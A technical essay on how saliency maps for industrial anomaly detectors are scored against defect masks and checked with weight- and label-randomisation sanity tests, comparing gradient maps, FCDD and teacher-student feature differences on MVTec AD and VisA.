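The second term measures whether the features point in the same direction. For teacher features of $(0,1,0)$, the student features $(0,0,1)$ and $(0,2.41,0)$ both have a squared distance of about 2. But a unit in the next layer that uses only the second feature would receive nothing from the first student and a strong signal from the second. The cosine term is 1 for the first student and 0 for the second. Salehi and colleagues set $\lambda$ so that both terms have about the same size before training.

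To make the map, they differentiate this score with respect to the image. Their formula is the full derivative, including the path through the teacher, but in the text they mention only a backward pass through the student.

They scored the maps against the masks of MVTec AD, with these results for pixel AUROC in per cent:

| Method | Without blur | With blur | Gain from blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 86.16 | 90.51 | 4.35 |
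| SmoothGrad | 86.97 | 90.54 | 3.57 |
| Guided backpropagation | 84.38 | 90.08 | 5.70 |
| Gap between best and worst | 2.59 | 0.46 | |

Without the blur, guided backpropagation does worst. Salehi and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to reconstruct the image instead of explaining the score. Another possible cause is that the rule deletes negative signals, which distorts the comparison between teacher and student. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

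With the blur, the three methods score almost the same, and Salehi and colleagues chose plain gradients because SmoothGrad takes much more computation. The remaining gap is too small to rank the methods. Plain gradients score 90.51% in this comparison but 90.71% in the paper's main results, an unexplained difference of 0.20 percentage points that is nearly half the gap between the best and worst methods. The comparison also covers only one type of detector and one dataset, and has no error bars.

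Guided backpropagation's score of 90% on real defects is the more troubling result, because the method largely redraws the input image, according to theory and experiments on classifiers. The table is consistent with two explanations. The guided maps may contain more information about this detector than the theory suggests, or a blurred drawing of a product's edges may already score close to 90% on MVTec AD, in which case the other two scores are also less impressive.

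The scores behind the average also vary widely between products. Plain gradients scored 98.1% on leather but 76.5% on transistors, where some defects consist of missing or misplaced parts.

### A detector whose output is already a map

Liznerski and colleagues avoid gradients by building the map into a one-class detector, called Fully Convolutional Data Description (FCDD). Its network has only convolutional and pooling layers and ends in a single grid of numbers, $\phi(x)$, with 28 by 28 cells for MVTec AD. The detector converts each number into a non-negative anomaly value and adds them up:

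$$A_{ij}(x)=\sqrt{\phi_{ij}(x)^2+1}-1,\qquad s(x)=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}(x).$$

Training pushes the sum down for normal images and up for anomalous ones. On MVTec AD, the anomalous training images are normal photographs with coloured blobs pasted in, which Liznerski and colleagues call "confetti noise". The grid $A$ is the map, and it accounts for the whole score because each cell's share of the sum is also its share of the score. It does not show what inside a cell's 62-pixel-wide receptive field caused a high value.

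The grid is enlarged by placing a Gaussian at the centre of each cell's receptive field, scaling it by the cell's value and adding the Gaussians together. Raising the Gaussian's width, $\sigma$, from 4 to 14 pixels increased the average pixel AUROC from 0.857 to 0.922 with no change to the detector. That gain of 6.5 points is larger than any in the table above, and it shows how easily someone could improve a score by tuning the blur on the test masks.

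FCDD scored 0.92 in the final version of the paper, compared with 0.86 and 0.82 for the errors of two autoencoders. In the first version, adding one marked real example of each defect type (three to eight images per product) raised FCDD's score from 0.88 to 0.94.

The comparison with gradient maps is much weaker. Liznerski and colleagues made those maps from another one-class detector, which has fully connected layers, and blurred them with the same Gaussian as their own maps. They judged the gradient maps only by eye and gave no pixel AUROC for them, although they had the masks and code to calculate it. The pixel AUROCs therefore show that FCDD locates defects better than those autoencoders, but not that it locates them better than gradient maps.

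Building in a map that adds up to the alarm score slightly reduces detection accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, FCDD separates normal from anomalous images with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.96 for the detector with fully connected layers. On ImageNet, the figures are 0.94 and 0.97.

### Gradient maps against direct feature comparison

Most teacher-student detectors now skip the gradient too. They compare the teacher's and student's features at each position and show the differences as the map:

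$$M_{ij}=\sum_l\Big(1-\cos\big(T_l(i,j),\,S_l(i,j)\big)\Big),$$

after enlarging each layer's grid to the size of the image. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Reverse Distillation for Anomaly Detection*, use this formula, blur the map with $\sigma=4$ and take its highest value as the anomaly score. An alarm then comes directly from the brightest point on the map.

Liu and colleagues' detector extends Reverse Distillation, in which the student rebuilds the teacher's features from a compressed code. They add artificial defects to the training images and train the teacher as well, so that its features change more where there is a defect. A third network with frozen weights supplies the normal features for comparison. The next table shows their results on MVTec AD beside those of two earlier detectors and the gradient maps of Salehi and colleagues. STPM, from 2021,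 compares the features of a teacher and a similar student position by position.

| Detector | Source of the map | Pixel AUROC (%) | AUPRO (%) | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salehi and colleagues | Gradient | 90.7 | not given | not given |
| STPM | Feature differences | 97.0 | 92.1 | not given |
| Reverse Distillation | Feature differences | 98.0 | 94.7 | 61.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Feature differences | 99.0 | 96.3 | 72.4 |

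A random defect-free pixel scores higher than a random defective one about 9% of the time on the gradient maps and 1% of the time on the best feature map. The mapping method is probably not the only reason for this gap, because the networks and image sizes also differ. Still, the patch detector in *CutPaste* also located defects better than Grad-CAM did.

Two papers from 2026 report results in the same range. *Industrial Surface Defect Detection via Diffusion Generation and Asymmetric Student-Teacher Network* reports a pixel AUROC of 98.3% and an AUPRO of 95.6%. *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* reports 97.3% for a reconstruction-based detector in the harder setting where one model handles all the products.

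Pixel AUROC has had little room to improve for years. The survey *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Localization in Industrial Images* (2022) already lists a detector at 98.6%. *A Masked Reverse Knowledge Distillation Method Incorporating Global and Local Information* (Jiang, Cao and Shen, 2025) reports 98.4% for a method that first appeared in a journal in 2023. Average precision separates the newer detectors more clearly. It rose by more than eleven points from Reverse Distillation to the detector of Liu and colleagues, while pixel AUROC rose by one.

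The most recent gradient results come from Das and Bhuyan. Their training data was contaminated, so their scores are not comparable with those above, but they ran other detectors under the same conditions. PaDiM fits a Gaussian to the normal features at each position. DeSTSeg combines a teacher-student pair with a network that learns to outline artificial defects. The table gives pixel AUROC in per cent for MVTec AD and VisA, another inspection dataset with twelve kinds of product.

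| Map | MVTec AD, 10% contaminated | MVTec AD, 20% | VisA, 10% | VisA, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and Bhuyan, gradients of three signals | 92.9 | 90.9 | 85.8 | 83.8 |
| Their earlier detector, gradient of one signal | 89.9 | 88.1 | 77.7 | 72.4 |
| PaDiM | 92.4 | 89.2 | 96.0 | 93.1 |
| DeSTSeg | 93.4 | 88.8 | 94.7 | 92.5 |

On MVTec AD, the newer gradient maps perform about as well as the other methods and lead at 20% contamination. On VisA, they trail PaDiM by about ten points. Das and Bhuyan attribute the gap to the stronger methods being trained specifically to outline defects. That is true of DeSTSeg but not of PaDiM, which never trains on a mask, real or artificial. PaDiM also trains without real defects, unlike their detector.

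PatchCore did far worse in this experiment, falling to 35.3% on VisA. A score below 50% means defective pixels tended to get lower values than sound ones. The contamination is the likely reason. Das and Bhuyan took the contaminating images from the test set and added noise, so PatchCore may have stored features of the same defects it later had to find.

Direct feature comparison is the better choice for finding defects whenever the detector allows it. Gradients remain useful for detectors whose score cannot be split by position, such as those that average their feature maps before measuring a distance.

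### What a localisation score leaves open

A high score against the masks shows that a map tends to be brighter on defects, but not that the brightness comes from what the detector learned. For most photographs of objects, a pixel AUROC of 50% is too low a baseline, because defects lie on the object. Suppose the object fills 40% of the image and the defect 2.7%. A map that is uniformly bright on the object and dark elsewhere has no information about the defect, but its pixel AUROC is 81% if ties count as half.

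A low score does not prove that a map is wrong, either. Liznerski and colleagues trained FCDD on photographs of horses, about a fifth of which had a watermark in the lower left corner. They swapped the labels so that the map would show what the detector treated as typical of a horse. In some images, the map highlighted the watermark. Such a map would score badly against a mask of the horse, but it reveals that the detector was relying on the watermark.

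Two controls would make localisation scores easier to interpret. The first is an edge detector, such as a Sobel filter. An engineer runs it on each test photograph and applies the same resizing, blurring and opening as for the gradient map. The resulting edge map uses no information from the anomaly detector or about what is normal. If the edge map scores 89% and the gradient map scores 90.5%, the gradient map's score is weak evidence that the network contributed anything. If the edge map scores only 70%, most of the gradient map's lead must come from something other than edges. The engineer should report the results separately for each product, since the edge map will probably do better on a smooth part with a scratch than on carpet, which has edges everywhere.

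The second control keeps the network architecture, score formula and post-processing but uses random weights, so it also picks up effects of the architecture that an edge detector misses. In a teacher-student detector, both networks need random weights, and the student must stay untrained, because a student that learns to imitate a random teacher on normal images may become a working detector, and its map would no longer be a control. It helps to report how well the random version separates defective from normal images, which should be close to chance.

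If the engineer tries several blur widths for the gradient map, they should try the same widths for each control, preferably on images left out of the final score. Repeating the random-weights control with several sets of weights shows how much its score varies by chance. Calculating the difference between map and control for each image before averaging shows whether a few easy images produce most of the map's lead.

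None of the papers cited here reports either control for localisation scores on MVTec AD, though others may. Adebayo et al. and Nie et al. compared guided maps with edge detectors, but for image classifiers and without defect masks. Neither control requires training, so anyone who already has the masks and the mapping code can easily add both.

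## Testing the map by randomising the network's weights

A detector with random weights has learned nothing about defects or normal products. If its map of a scratched nut looks like the trained detector's map, the trained detector's map cannot be showing what that detector learned. Adebayo and colleagues used this idea to build a test for image classifiers, called the weight-randomisation test or model parameter randomisation test. The test compares two maps, so it needs neither defect masks nor retraining.

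### Running the test

An engineer first computes the trained network's map for each test image and saves the raw values. Cascading randomisation then starts at the output. The engineer replaces the top layer's weights with random numbers, computes the maps again and compares them with the originals. The next layer down then becomes random as well, and so on until no trained weights remain. In the other version of the test, the engineer restores the trained weights after each comparison, so that only one layer is random at a time. For a network with four layers, numbered from the image upwards, the stages are:

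| Stage | Random layers, cascading | Random layer, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4, 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 |

The cascade shows how much of the network must be randomised before the map changes. Randomising one layer at a time shows which layers the map depends on when the others keep their trained weights. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also lists a cascade that starts at the input layer and a version that randomises all layers at once.

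The random numbers have to replace everything a layer has learned. In Inception v3, a large image classifier, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights, the biases and the batch-normalisation variables, which rescale each channel. The target has to stay the same throughout, so a classifier's map must always be computed for the same class output, even if the randomised network gives another class a higher score. For Grad-CAM, the convolutional layer used to compute the map must also stay the same.

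For their small CNN, they drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. One of the paper's reviewers asked what justified using a different initialisation from the one used in training. The choice can matter in a deep network without normalisation layers. A 3-by-3 convolution over 64 channels sums 576 products, and with ReLUs and weights this small, each layer shrinks the signal to about 17% of its strength. After ten layers, about one fifty-millionth remains, and the score hardly responds to the image. Using the same initialisation as in training avoids this, because common initialisation schemes keep the size of the signal steady across layers.

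One random draw of the weights can also be unusual, so the test is worth repeating with several. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two further changes, which are to average the results over noisy copies of each image and to compare how complex the map is before and after randomisation.

### Four measures of similarity

The map of a random network may be a million times fainter than the original, so the engineer has to scale both to a common range. Dividing each map by its largest absolute value keeps zero at zero. Stretching each map so that its minimum becomes −1 and its maximum becomes 1 can move zero. For example, it turns $(-1, 0, 3)$ into $(-1, -0.5, 1)$, so a pixel with no influence appears to have a negative influence. Both methods preserve the order of the signed values, but stretching can change the order of their absolute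 values.

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures. Two of them are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces every value by its position in the ranking and then correlates the positions. For $n$ pixels without ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s two ranks. The result is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The first version ranks the absolute values and the second ranks the signed values. The choice can reverse the result, as two maps of five pixels show.

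| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 5 | −4 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Map after randomisation | −5 | 4 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| Signed rank, original | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Signed rank, after randomisation | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The absolute values are identical, so the absolute version gives 1.0. The signed ranks differ by 4 at each of the first two pixels, so the signed version gives $1 - 6\cdot 32/120 = -0.6$. Someone who displays absolute values would see the same picture twice, even though brightening the first pixel raises the score in one network and lowers it in the other. An engineer should therefore compute both versions and treat the absolute one as a measure of what the operator sees.

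The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small windows of the two maps. For windows $x$ and $y$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The program slides the window across the maps, with a width of 5 pixels in this case, and averages the results. Two windows that are both blank score exactly 1. Suppose two maps each have one bright blob covering a tenth of the image, in different places. About 80% of the windows are blank in both maps, so the average is about 0.8 even if the windows on the blobs score zero.

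The fourth measure divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels and computes a histogram of gradients for each cell, which records how strongly the values change in each direction. It then correlates the two maps' histograms. The correlation is higher when the maps have edges in the same places with the same orientations. In the common software package that Adebayo and colleagues used, an edge from dark to light counts the same as one from light to dark, so a map and its negative have identical histograms.

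Cosine similarity is a poor choice for comparing smooth positive maps. Two unrelated maps whose values vary by 30% around a common mean have a cosine similarity of about $1/(1+0.3^2) = 0.92$. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.919 after full randomisation for a Grad-CAM variant on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The rank correlation was 0.028, and the highest tenth of the patches overlapped by 19%, compared with about 10% for unrelated rankings.

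This last measure, the overlap between the highest-ranked places, is a useful addition to the original four measures because operators mostly look at the brightest spots. Feeney and Hughes used a version of it in *Evaluating the Use of Reconstruction Error for Novelty Localization* (2021) to compare gradient maps with residual maps. They also measured the distance from each top pixel in one map to the nearest top pixel in the other, because a one-pixel shift can reduce the overlap to zero.

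### Results on image classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues applied the cascade to Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, a dataset of everyday photographs. The correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 93.9% of test images. They randomised it in 17 stages, one block of layers at a time. They also tested a CNN with two convolutional layers and a network of three fully connected layers, each trained on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing).

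| Method | What happened to the map in the cascade | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed sharply once the top layer was random | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Changed sharply once the top layer was random | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed as the upper layers became random | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changed as the upper layers became random | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Kept the outline of the object, but lost the pattern of signs | Depends on the measure |

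Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph and multiplies the average by the change in each pixel. For both methods in the last row, the absolute rank correlation stayed high while the signed correlation soon fell to about zero. Multiplying by the image causes much of the similarity. Most pixels in MNIST are black, with a value of zero, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient is. One reviewer therefore doubted that the effect would be as strong on natural photographs.

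Adebayo and colleagues took a network that estimates a child's age from a skeletal X-ray and replaced all its weights with random numbers. The guided-backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from the trained network's map. This fits the theory that guided backpropagation partly recovers its input. A doctor who used the map to check an age estimate would see the shapes of the bones rather than what the network had learned about age.

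Grad-CAM's pass rests on rank correlation and visible changes in its maps, not on SSIM. Its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed near the top of the range, as did those of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM's scores are probably high because its maps are smooth and often blank over much of the image, as in the example with two blobs. Plain gradients have the opposite problem, because their grain lowers SSIM even between maps that are bright in the same broad area. *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks* (2023) raises objections to this kind of comparison.

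A later experiment also found that Grad-CAM depends on the weights, but it contradicts the earlier result for plain gradients. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) applied cascading randomisation to an Inception v3 trained to recognise an abnormality in medical images. Grad-CAM maps degraded strongly, but plain gradients did not degrade significantly, either in rank correlation or in overlap with boxes drawn around the abnormality. The network was a supervised classifier with an AUROC of 0.98, so a weak model does not explain the result. Plain gradients passed this test on ImageNet, but an engineer cannot assume they will pass it on a new network.

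### The correction of 2020

In November 2020, Adebayo and colleagues updated the guided-backpropagation experiments in their paper because of a bug. They reported that their results and conclusions remained the same.

In 2018, before the paper was published, a reviewer noticed that it described guided backpropagation as setting activations to zero instead of gradients, and asked whether the implementation was correct. The reviewer also found that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical to the guided-backpropagation maps, even in a corner where the Grad-CAM map was zero and the product of the two should have been zero too. If the program never multiplied the two maps, the failure of Guided Grad-CAM in that version only repeated the failure of guided backpropagation. It is not clear whether the bug corrected in 2020 was the one the reviewer suspected.

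Nie and colleagues derived the same behaviour of guided backpropagation from theory and observed it in their own experiments, so the finding does not depend on this code alone. The independent evidence for Guided Grad-CAM is weaker, and one of the two factors it multiplies, the Grad-CAM map, does change when the weights do. A sensible precaution is to compute the product by hand on one image and confirm that it is zero wherever either factor is zero.

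### Object detectors and distances between images

Anomaly detectors differ from classifiers in ways that affect the test, but two precedents involve models more like anomaly detectors. The first concerns object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in a photograph and label them. The second concerns the distance between two images in a network's feature space, which resembles the distance from normal data in a one-class detector.

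Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad. They applied them to three object detectors on 15 photographs, randomising the weights from the last layers backwards. They made maps for both the class of an object and the coordinates of its box, then compared the class maps by SSIM and scored the maps against a visual checklist. A map from the randomised network lost points if, for example, it looked like an edge drawing or contained artefacts.

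| Object detector | Checklist score, guided backpropagation | Checklist score, integrated gradients | Behaviour with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | Noise |
| SSD | 5 | 5 | Sharp edges |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 | Checkerboard pattern with guided backpropagation |

Adding SmoothGrad changed none of these scores. Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because this network has no ReLUs, so the guided rule never applies and the program returns the plain gradient. For Faster R-CNN, the checkerboard raised SSIM because a similar grid appeared before and after randomisation, although its centre moved. Both effects could easily occur in an anomaly detector, and an engineer who looked only at the scores would misread them.

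Padmanabhan and colleagues also reach two different conclusions from the same experiments. In discussing their results, they write that all the methods pass because every map changed in some respect, but in their closing section they write that only EfficientDet-D0 produces maps that pass. They contradict themselves because they did not decide in advance how much a map must change to pass. Choosing a measure of change and a threshold before running the test would prevent this.

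In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, Meijer and Bos (2025) explain why a network places two images close together or far apart. Their method, which uses no gradients, covers random parts of one image with 1,000 masks and measures the distance to the other image each time. It builds the map from the 10% of masks that gave the largest distances and the 10% that gave the smallest.

Meijer and Bos tested it on one pair of images, a bee and a fly, with a 16-layer classifier. In both cascades, from the top and from the bottom, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.30 or below from the first stage onward. When they randomised one layer at a time, the correlation was higher for twelve of the sixteen layers, between 0.32 and 0.92. The cascades support their conclusion that the map depends strongly on the network. The value of 0.92 could mean that the map does not depend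 on that layer, or that the layer has little effect on the distance. They do not report how much the distance changed, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

### Which part of an anomaly detector to randomise

A search of arXiv found no published paper that ran the weight-randomisation test on a one-class detector, a reconstruction model or a teacher-student detector. The search did not cover the medical literature, where one may exist. Some papers rely on the results for classifiers instead. Feeney and Hughes chose plain gradients for their autoencoder partly because they had done well in randomisation tests, but did not run the test on the autoencoder itself. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues, 2026) checked Grad-CAM and several gradient maps by replacing parts of the input, but did not randomise the weights.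 The following procedures are therefore proposals, and their numbers are invented.

An anomaly detector often combines a pretrained network with a second part fitted to normal products. The main difficulty is that randomising both at once does not show which one the map depends on. The parts can be randomised separately instead. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) kept the pretrained image network of an object detector and randomised only the part that turns its features into detected objects. The maps became very noisy but still had some highlights on relevant objects, which presumably came from the pretrained part.

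**Frozen network with a fitted Gaussian.** The normal products affect only the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, so the cascade starts with them. One way to randomise them is to shuffle the entries of $\mu$ and apply the same shuffle to the rows and columns of $\Sigma$. The Gaussian keeps its overall shape but describes the wrong features. In one example, two features have equal spread and the image shows a scratch beside some engraved letters.

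| | Scratch feature | Letter feature | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.50 | 0.92 | |
| Fitted mean | 0.10 | 0.90 | |
| Deviation | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Mean after the shuffle | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| Deviation after the shuffle | −0.40 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The score first depends on the scratch and then mostly on the letters, so the map should move from the scratch to the letters. If it still marks the scratch, it does not depend on what the detector has learned about normal products, though it may depend on the pretrained network.

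The cascade then continues into the pretrained network, and the engineer has to decide whether to refit the Gaussian. Without refitting, the random features are unrelated to the old mean. If they are all close to zero, $z-\mu$ is close to $-\mu$ for every image. With averaged ReLU features of equal spread, every Grad-CAM weight is then negative and the map is blank. The map has changed only because the Gaussian no longer matches the network. Refitting the Gaussian to the random network's features for normal images gives a consistent detector that lacks only the pretraining, so the comparison is more informative. Similarly, a detector that uses stored features has to store new ones from the random network.

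The simplest case is a one-class network trained from scratch. Engineers usually set its centre $c$ to the average of the untrained network's features for normal images, so saving the weights before training gives them a suitable random detector with its own centre.

In a teacher-student detector, everything learned about normal products is in the student's weights, so the test should randomise these first and leave the teacher unchanged. If the random weights are small, the student's features are close to zero, and the score then measures the strength of the teacher's features instead of the disagreement between the networks.

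| Place | Teacher | Trained student | Squared difference | Random student | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Engraved logo | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.01 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Plain metal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

After randomisation, the brightest place on the map should change from the scratch to the logo. If the logo was already the brightest place on the trained detector's map, that map probably showed what strongly activates the teacher, as guided backpropagation tends to do. The rank correlation between the two columns of differences is still 0.5, because plain metal comes last in both. The overlap of the single brightest place is zero, so it reflects the change better.

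If the score adds up differences from several layers, randomising the student's deepest block affects only the terms that depend on it, so the rest of the map should not change. Recording each layer's share of the score shows how large a change to expect. If both networks are randomised, they need different random seeds. With the same architecture and seed, they would be identical, and the score would be zero for every image.

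**Reconstruction model.** The cascade starts at the last layer of the decoder, the half that rebuilds the image, and works back to the encoder. A decoder with small random weights returns almost the same flat grey $g$ for any input. Its Jacobian $J_r$ is then close to zero, so the gradient of the squared error becomes

$$2(I-J_r)^\top(x-r(x))\approx 2(x-g).$$

The random autoencoder's map shows the product. The trained autoencoder's map may also follow the product's outline, where reconstruction is hardest. The two maps will then look alike for different reasons, and the trained map can fail the test misleadingly.

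Some autoencoders, including the one Elrashid and colleagues used, have skip connections, which pass features from the encoder directly to the decoder. If an engineer randomises a middle layer of such a network, the skip connections may still carry enough detail to rebuild the input. The reconstruction, the score and the map may then all stay nearly the same, in which case the map's stability is not evidence against it.

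### Confirming that the score has changed

An unchanged map counts against the method only if the detector has changed. *ODAM* (2023), which introduces a mapping method for object detectors, shows the randomised network's predictions beside its maps, and the predictions are completely wrong. For an anomaly detector, the engineer can score the whole test set at each stage and record both the AUROC for separating defective from normal images and the rank correlation between the new and original scores.

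Suppose a detector's AUROC is 95%. If randomising one layer leaves the AUROC at 94% and the new scores correlate with the original ones at 0.98, that layer hardly affects the scores, and the map need not change. If the AUROC falls to 52% and the correlation to 0.05 while the map stays the same, the map does not explain the score. Whether the detector still raises an alarm is less informative than either number, because a randomised detector may score every image above the old threshold.

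These numbers can also reveal mistakes in the test. Most anomaly detectors discard the top layer of a pretrained classifier, which computes its class outputs. Randomising that layer cannot change their anomaly scores, so every mapping method would appear to fail. A program that caches features on disk may also keep using those computed before the randomisation. In both cases, the scores stay exactly the same.

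A randomised detector's AUROC may stay above 50%. Random convolutions still respond to edges and brightness, and a detector refitted to these features may still detect a large stain. In that case, the engineer should report the AUROC beside the similarity of the maps instead of describing the detector as no better than chance.

### How much similarity to expect

Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise and found similarities within 0.002 of zero on all four measures. A baseline near zero is right for maps without structure but too low for product photographs. If the product fills 40% of the image and two maps both rank every product pixel above every background pixel, their rank correlation is 0.72 even when the rankings are otherwise unrelated. Computing the similarity only within the product's outline removes this effect.

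The engineer should compare Grad-CAM maps at their original size, which is only 64 values for an 8-by-8 grid. Rank correlations of 0.1 or 0.2, positive or negative, are common even between unrelated maps with 64 independent values, so a single image is weak evidence. The engineer should also count blank maps separately, because rank correlation is undefined when all the pixels in a map are equal. Comparing Grad-CAM's weighted sum before its final ReLU avoids most blank maps.

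Two more comparisons help to set a threshold. The trained detector's maps of different products show how much similarity comes from the shared layout alone. Maps of the same image from two detectors trained with different random seeds show how much similarity to expect when both detectors work. If different products score 0.3 and two working detectors score 0.9, a map whose similarity to the original falls to 0.35 after randomisation has lost nearly everything specific to the image. If two working detectors score only 0.4, the same fall to 0.35 is very weak evidence, and the engineer needs more images or a more stable map to draw a conclusion.

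## Testing the map with shuffled labels, and with other normal data when there are no labels

In a second test, called the label-randomisation test or data randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of networks trained on randomly assigned labels with those of networks trained on the correct ones. Unlike a network with random weights, a network trained on random labels has learned a great deal, but not the relationship between images and labels that its map is supposed to explain. Their motivating example is a set of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the maps stay the same when the diagnoses are randomised, they cannot explain how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

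### Running the test

The engineer shuffles the labels among the training images and trains a new network on them from scratch. No rule connects these labels to the images, so the network can only fit them by memorising the images. Adebayo and colleagues trained until the network gave more than 95% of the training images their shuffled label, but on test images it did no better than guessing. They then mapped the same test images with this network and with the one trained on the true labels, and compared the maps by eye and by rank correlation, as in the weight-randomisation test.

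Training accuracy has to be high because a network that has barely started to fit the shuffled labels may still be close to its random starting weights. The comparison would then mostly repeat the weight-randomisation test.

Adebayo and colleagues used the small CNN and the fully connected network from their earlier experiments, with MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing.

| Method | Map after training on shuffled labels |
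|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed, with bright areas that were more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Changed visibly, but still gave positive values to most of the digit |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Many signs changed, but the shape of the digit remained |

Guided backpropagation did worse in the weight-randomisation test, where its maps hardly changed. Its maps did change in the shuffled-label test, but the objection is that someone who saw only the map from the network trained on shuffled labels would still find it plausible. This is a judgement by eye, which numerical measures do not always support. Chaszczewicz counts only two methods as fully passing both tests, but points out that for some of the others, certain measures separated the two networks even though their maps looked alike.

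Digits also make the test harder to interpret. Their background is black, so the images differ only in their strokes, and a network that memorises digits has to use them. A map that marks the strokes may therefore be correct for both networks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) avoids this problem by putting a digit and a shape in the same image and training one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both marked the right object for each network.

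Other papers have used the label test to promote new methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) trained a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, on shuffled MNIST labels to over 98% accuracy. A handwritten 3 was still visible in the gradient-times-input map, but not in the map from the paper's own method, which adds a competitive selection of pixels. Barkan, Caciularu and colleagues (2021), in *GAM*, claim that a relative of Grad-CAM passes the test, based on example maps from a small network, also on MNIST. A few images of digits are weak evidence for a method that might be used on circuit boards.

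### Why the input shows through

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. The next table shows invented gradients from two unrelated networks for a row of six pixels, two of which belong to a stroke.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, network A | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
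| Gradient, network B | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Product, network A | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Product, network B | 0 | 0 | −0.54 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Both products show only the stroke, and the disagreement between the networks is visible only in the signs. The rank correlation is 0.92 for the absolute values and −1 for the signed values.

For a large image, we can calculate what to expect. Suppose a share $q$ of the pixels is equally bright, the rest are black, and the two networks have independent random gradients. If tied pixels share their average rank, the rank correlation of the absolute products is about

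$$\rho_{\text{abs}}=\frac{3(1-q)}{3(1-q)+q^2}.$$

This gives 0.98 when a fifth of the pixels are bright, although the gradients are unrelated. It gives 0.86 when half are bright and 0 when all are. If positive and negative gradients are equally common, the signed correlation is about zero in every case. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern when they randomised weights.

Natural photographs have few completely black pixels, but their brightness still varies. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied each of a set of ImageNet photographs by two independent sets of random numbers, compared the products, and found that the input dominated them too.

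Multiplying the gradient by pixel brightness can hide a defect in an inspection image. Suppose a dark scratch has a brightness of 0.05 on metal with a brightness of 0.8. With equal gradients, the metal's product is sixteen times the scratch's. If the program first subtracts 0.8 from every pixel, the metal becomes 0 and the scratch −0.75, so with the same gradients only the scratch appears. The picture therefore depends on a preprocessing step unrelated to what the network learned. Showing the gradient alone avoids this.

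### Shuffling the labels of a defect classifier

A supervised defect classifier has labels, so the test applies directly. The 95% rule needs adjusting because defects are rare. If 40 of 1,000 training images are labelled defective, a network that classifies every image as sound reaches 96% accuracy without memorising anything. The engineer should require high accuracy separately for the images labelled defective and those labelled sound. On held-out images with their true labels, the AUROC should be close to 50%.

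Many training set-ups make shuffled labels hard to memorise. Random crops and flips give the network a slightly different image each time, and weight decay makes arbitrary labels harder to fit by penalising large weights. If the engineer turns these off for the shuffled-label network, the true-label network needs retraining without them too, or the two will differ in more than their labels. The label test may take three training runs, including one for a second true-label network as a baseline for the similarity to expect. The weight test takes none, so it makes sense to do it first.

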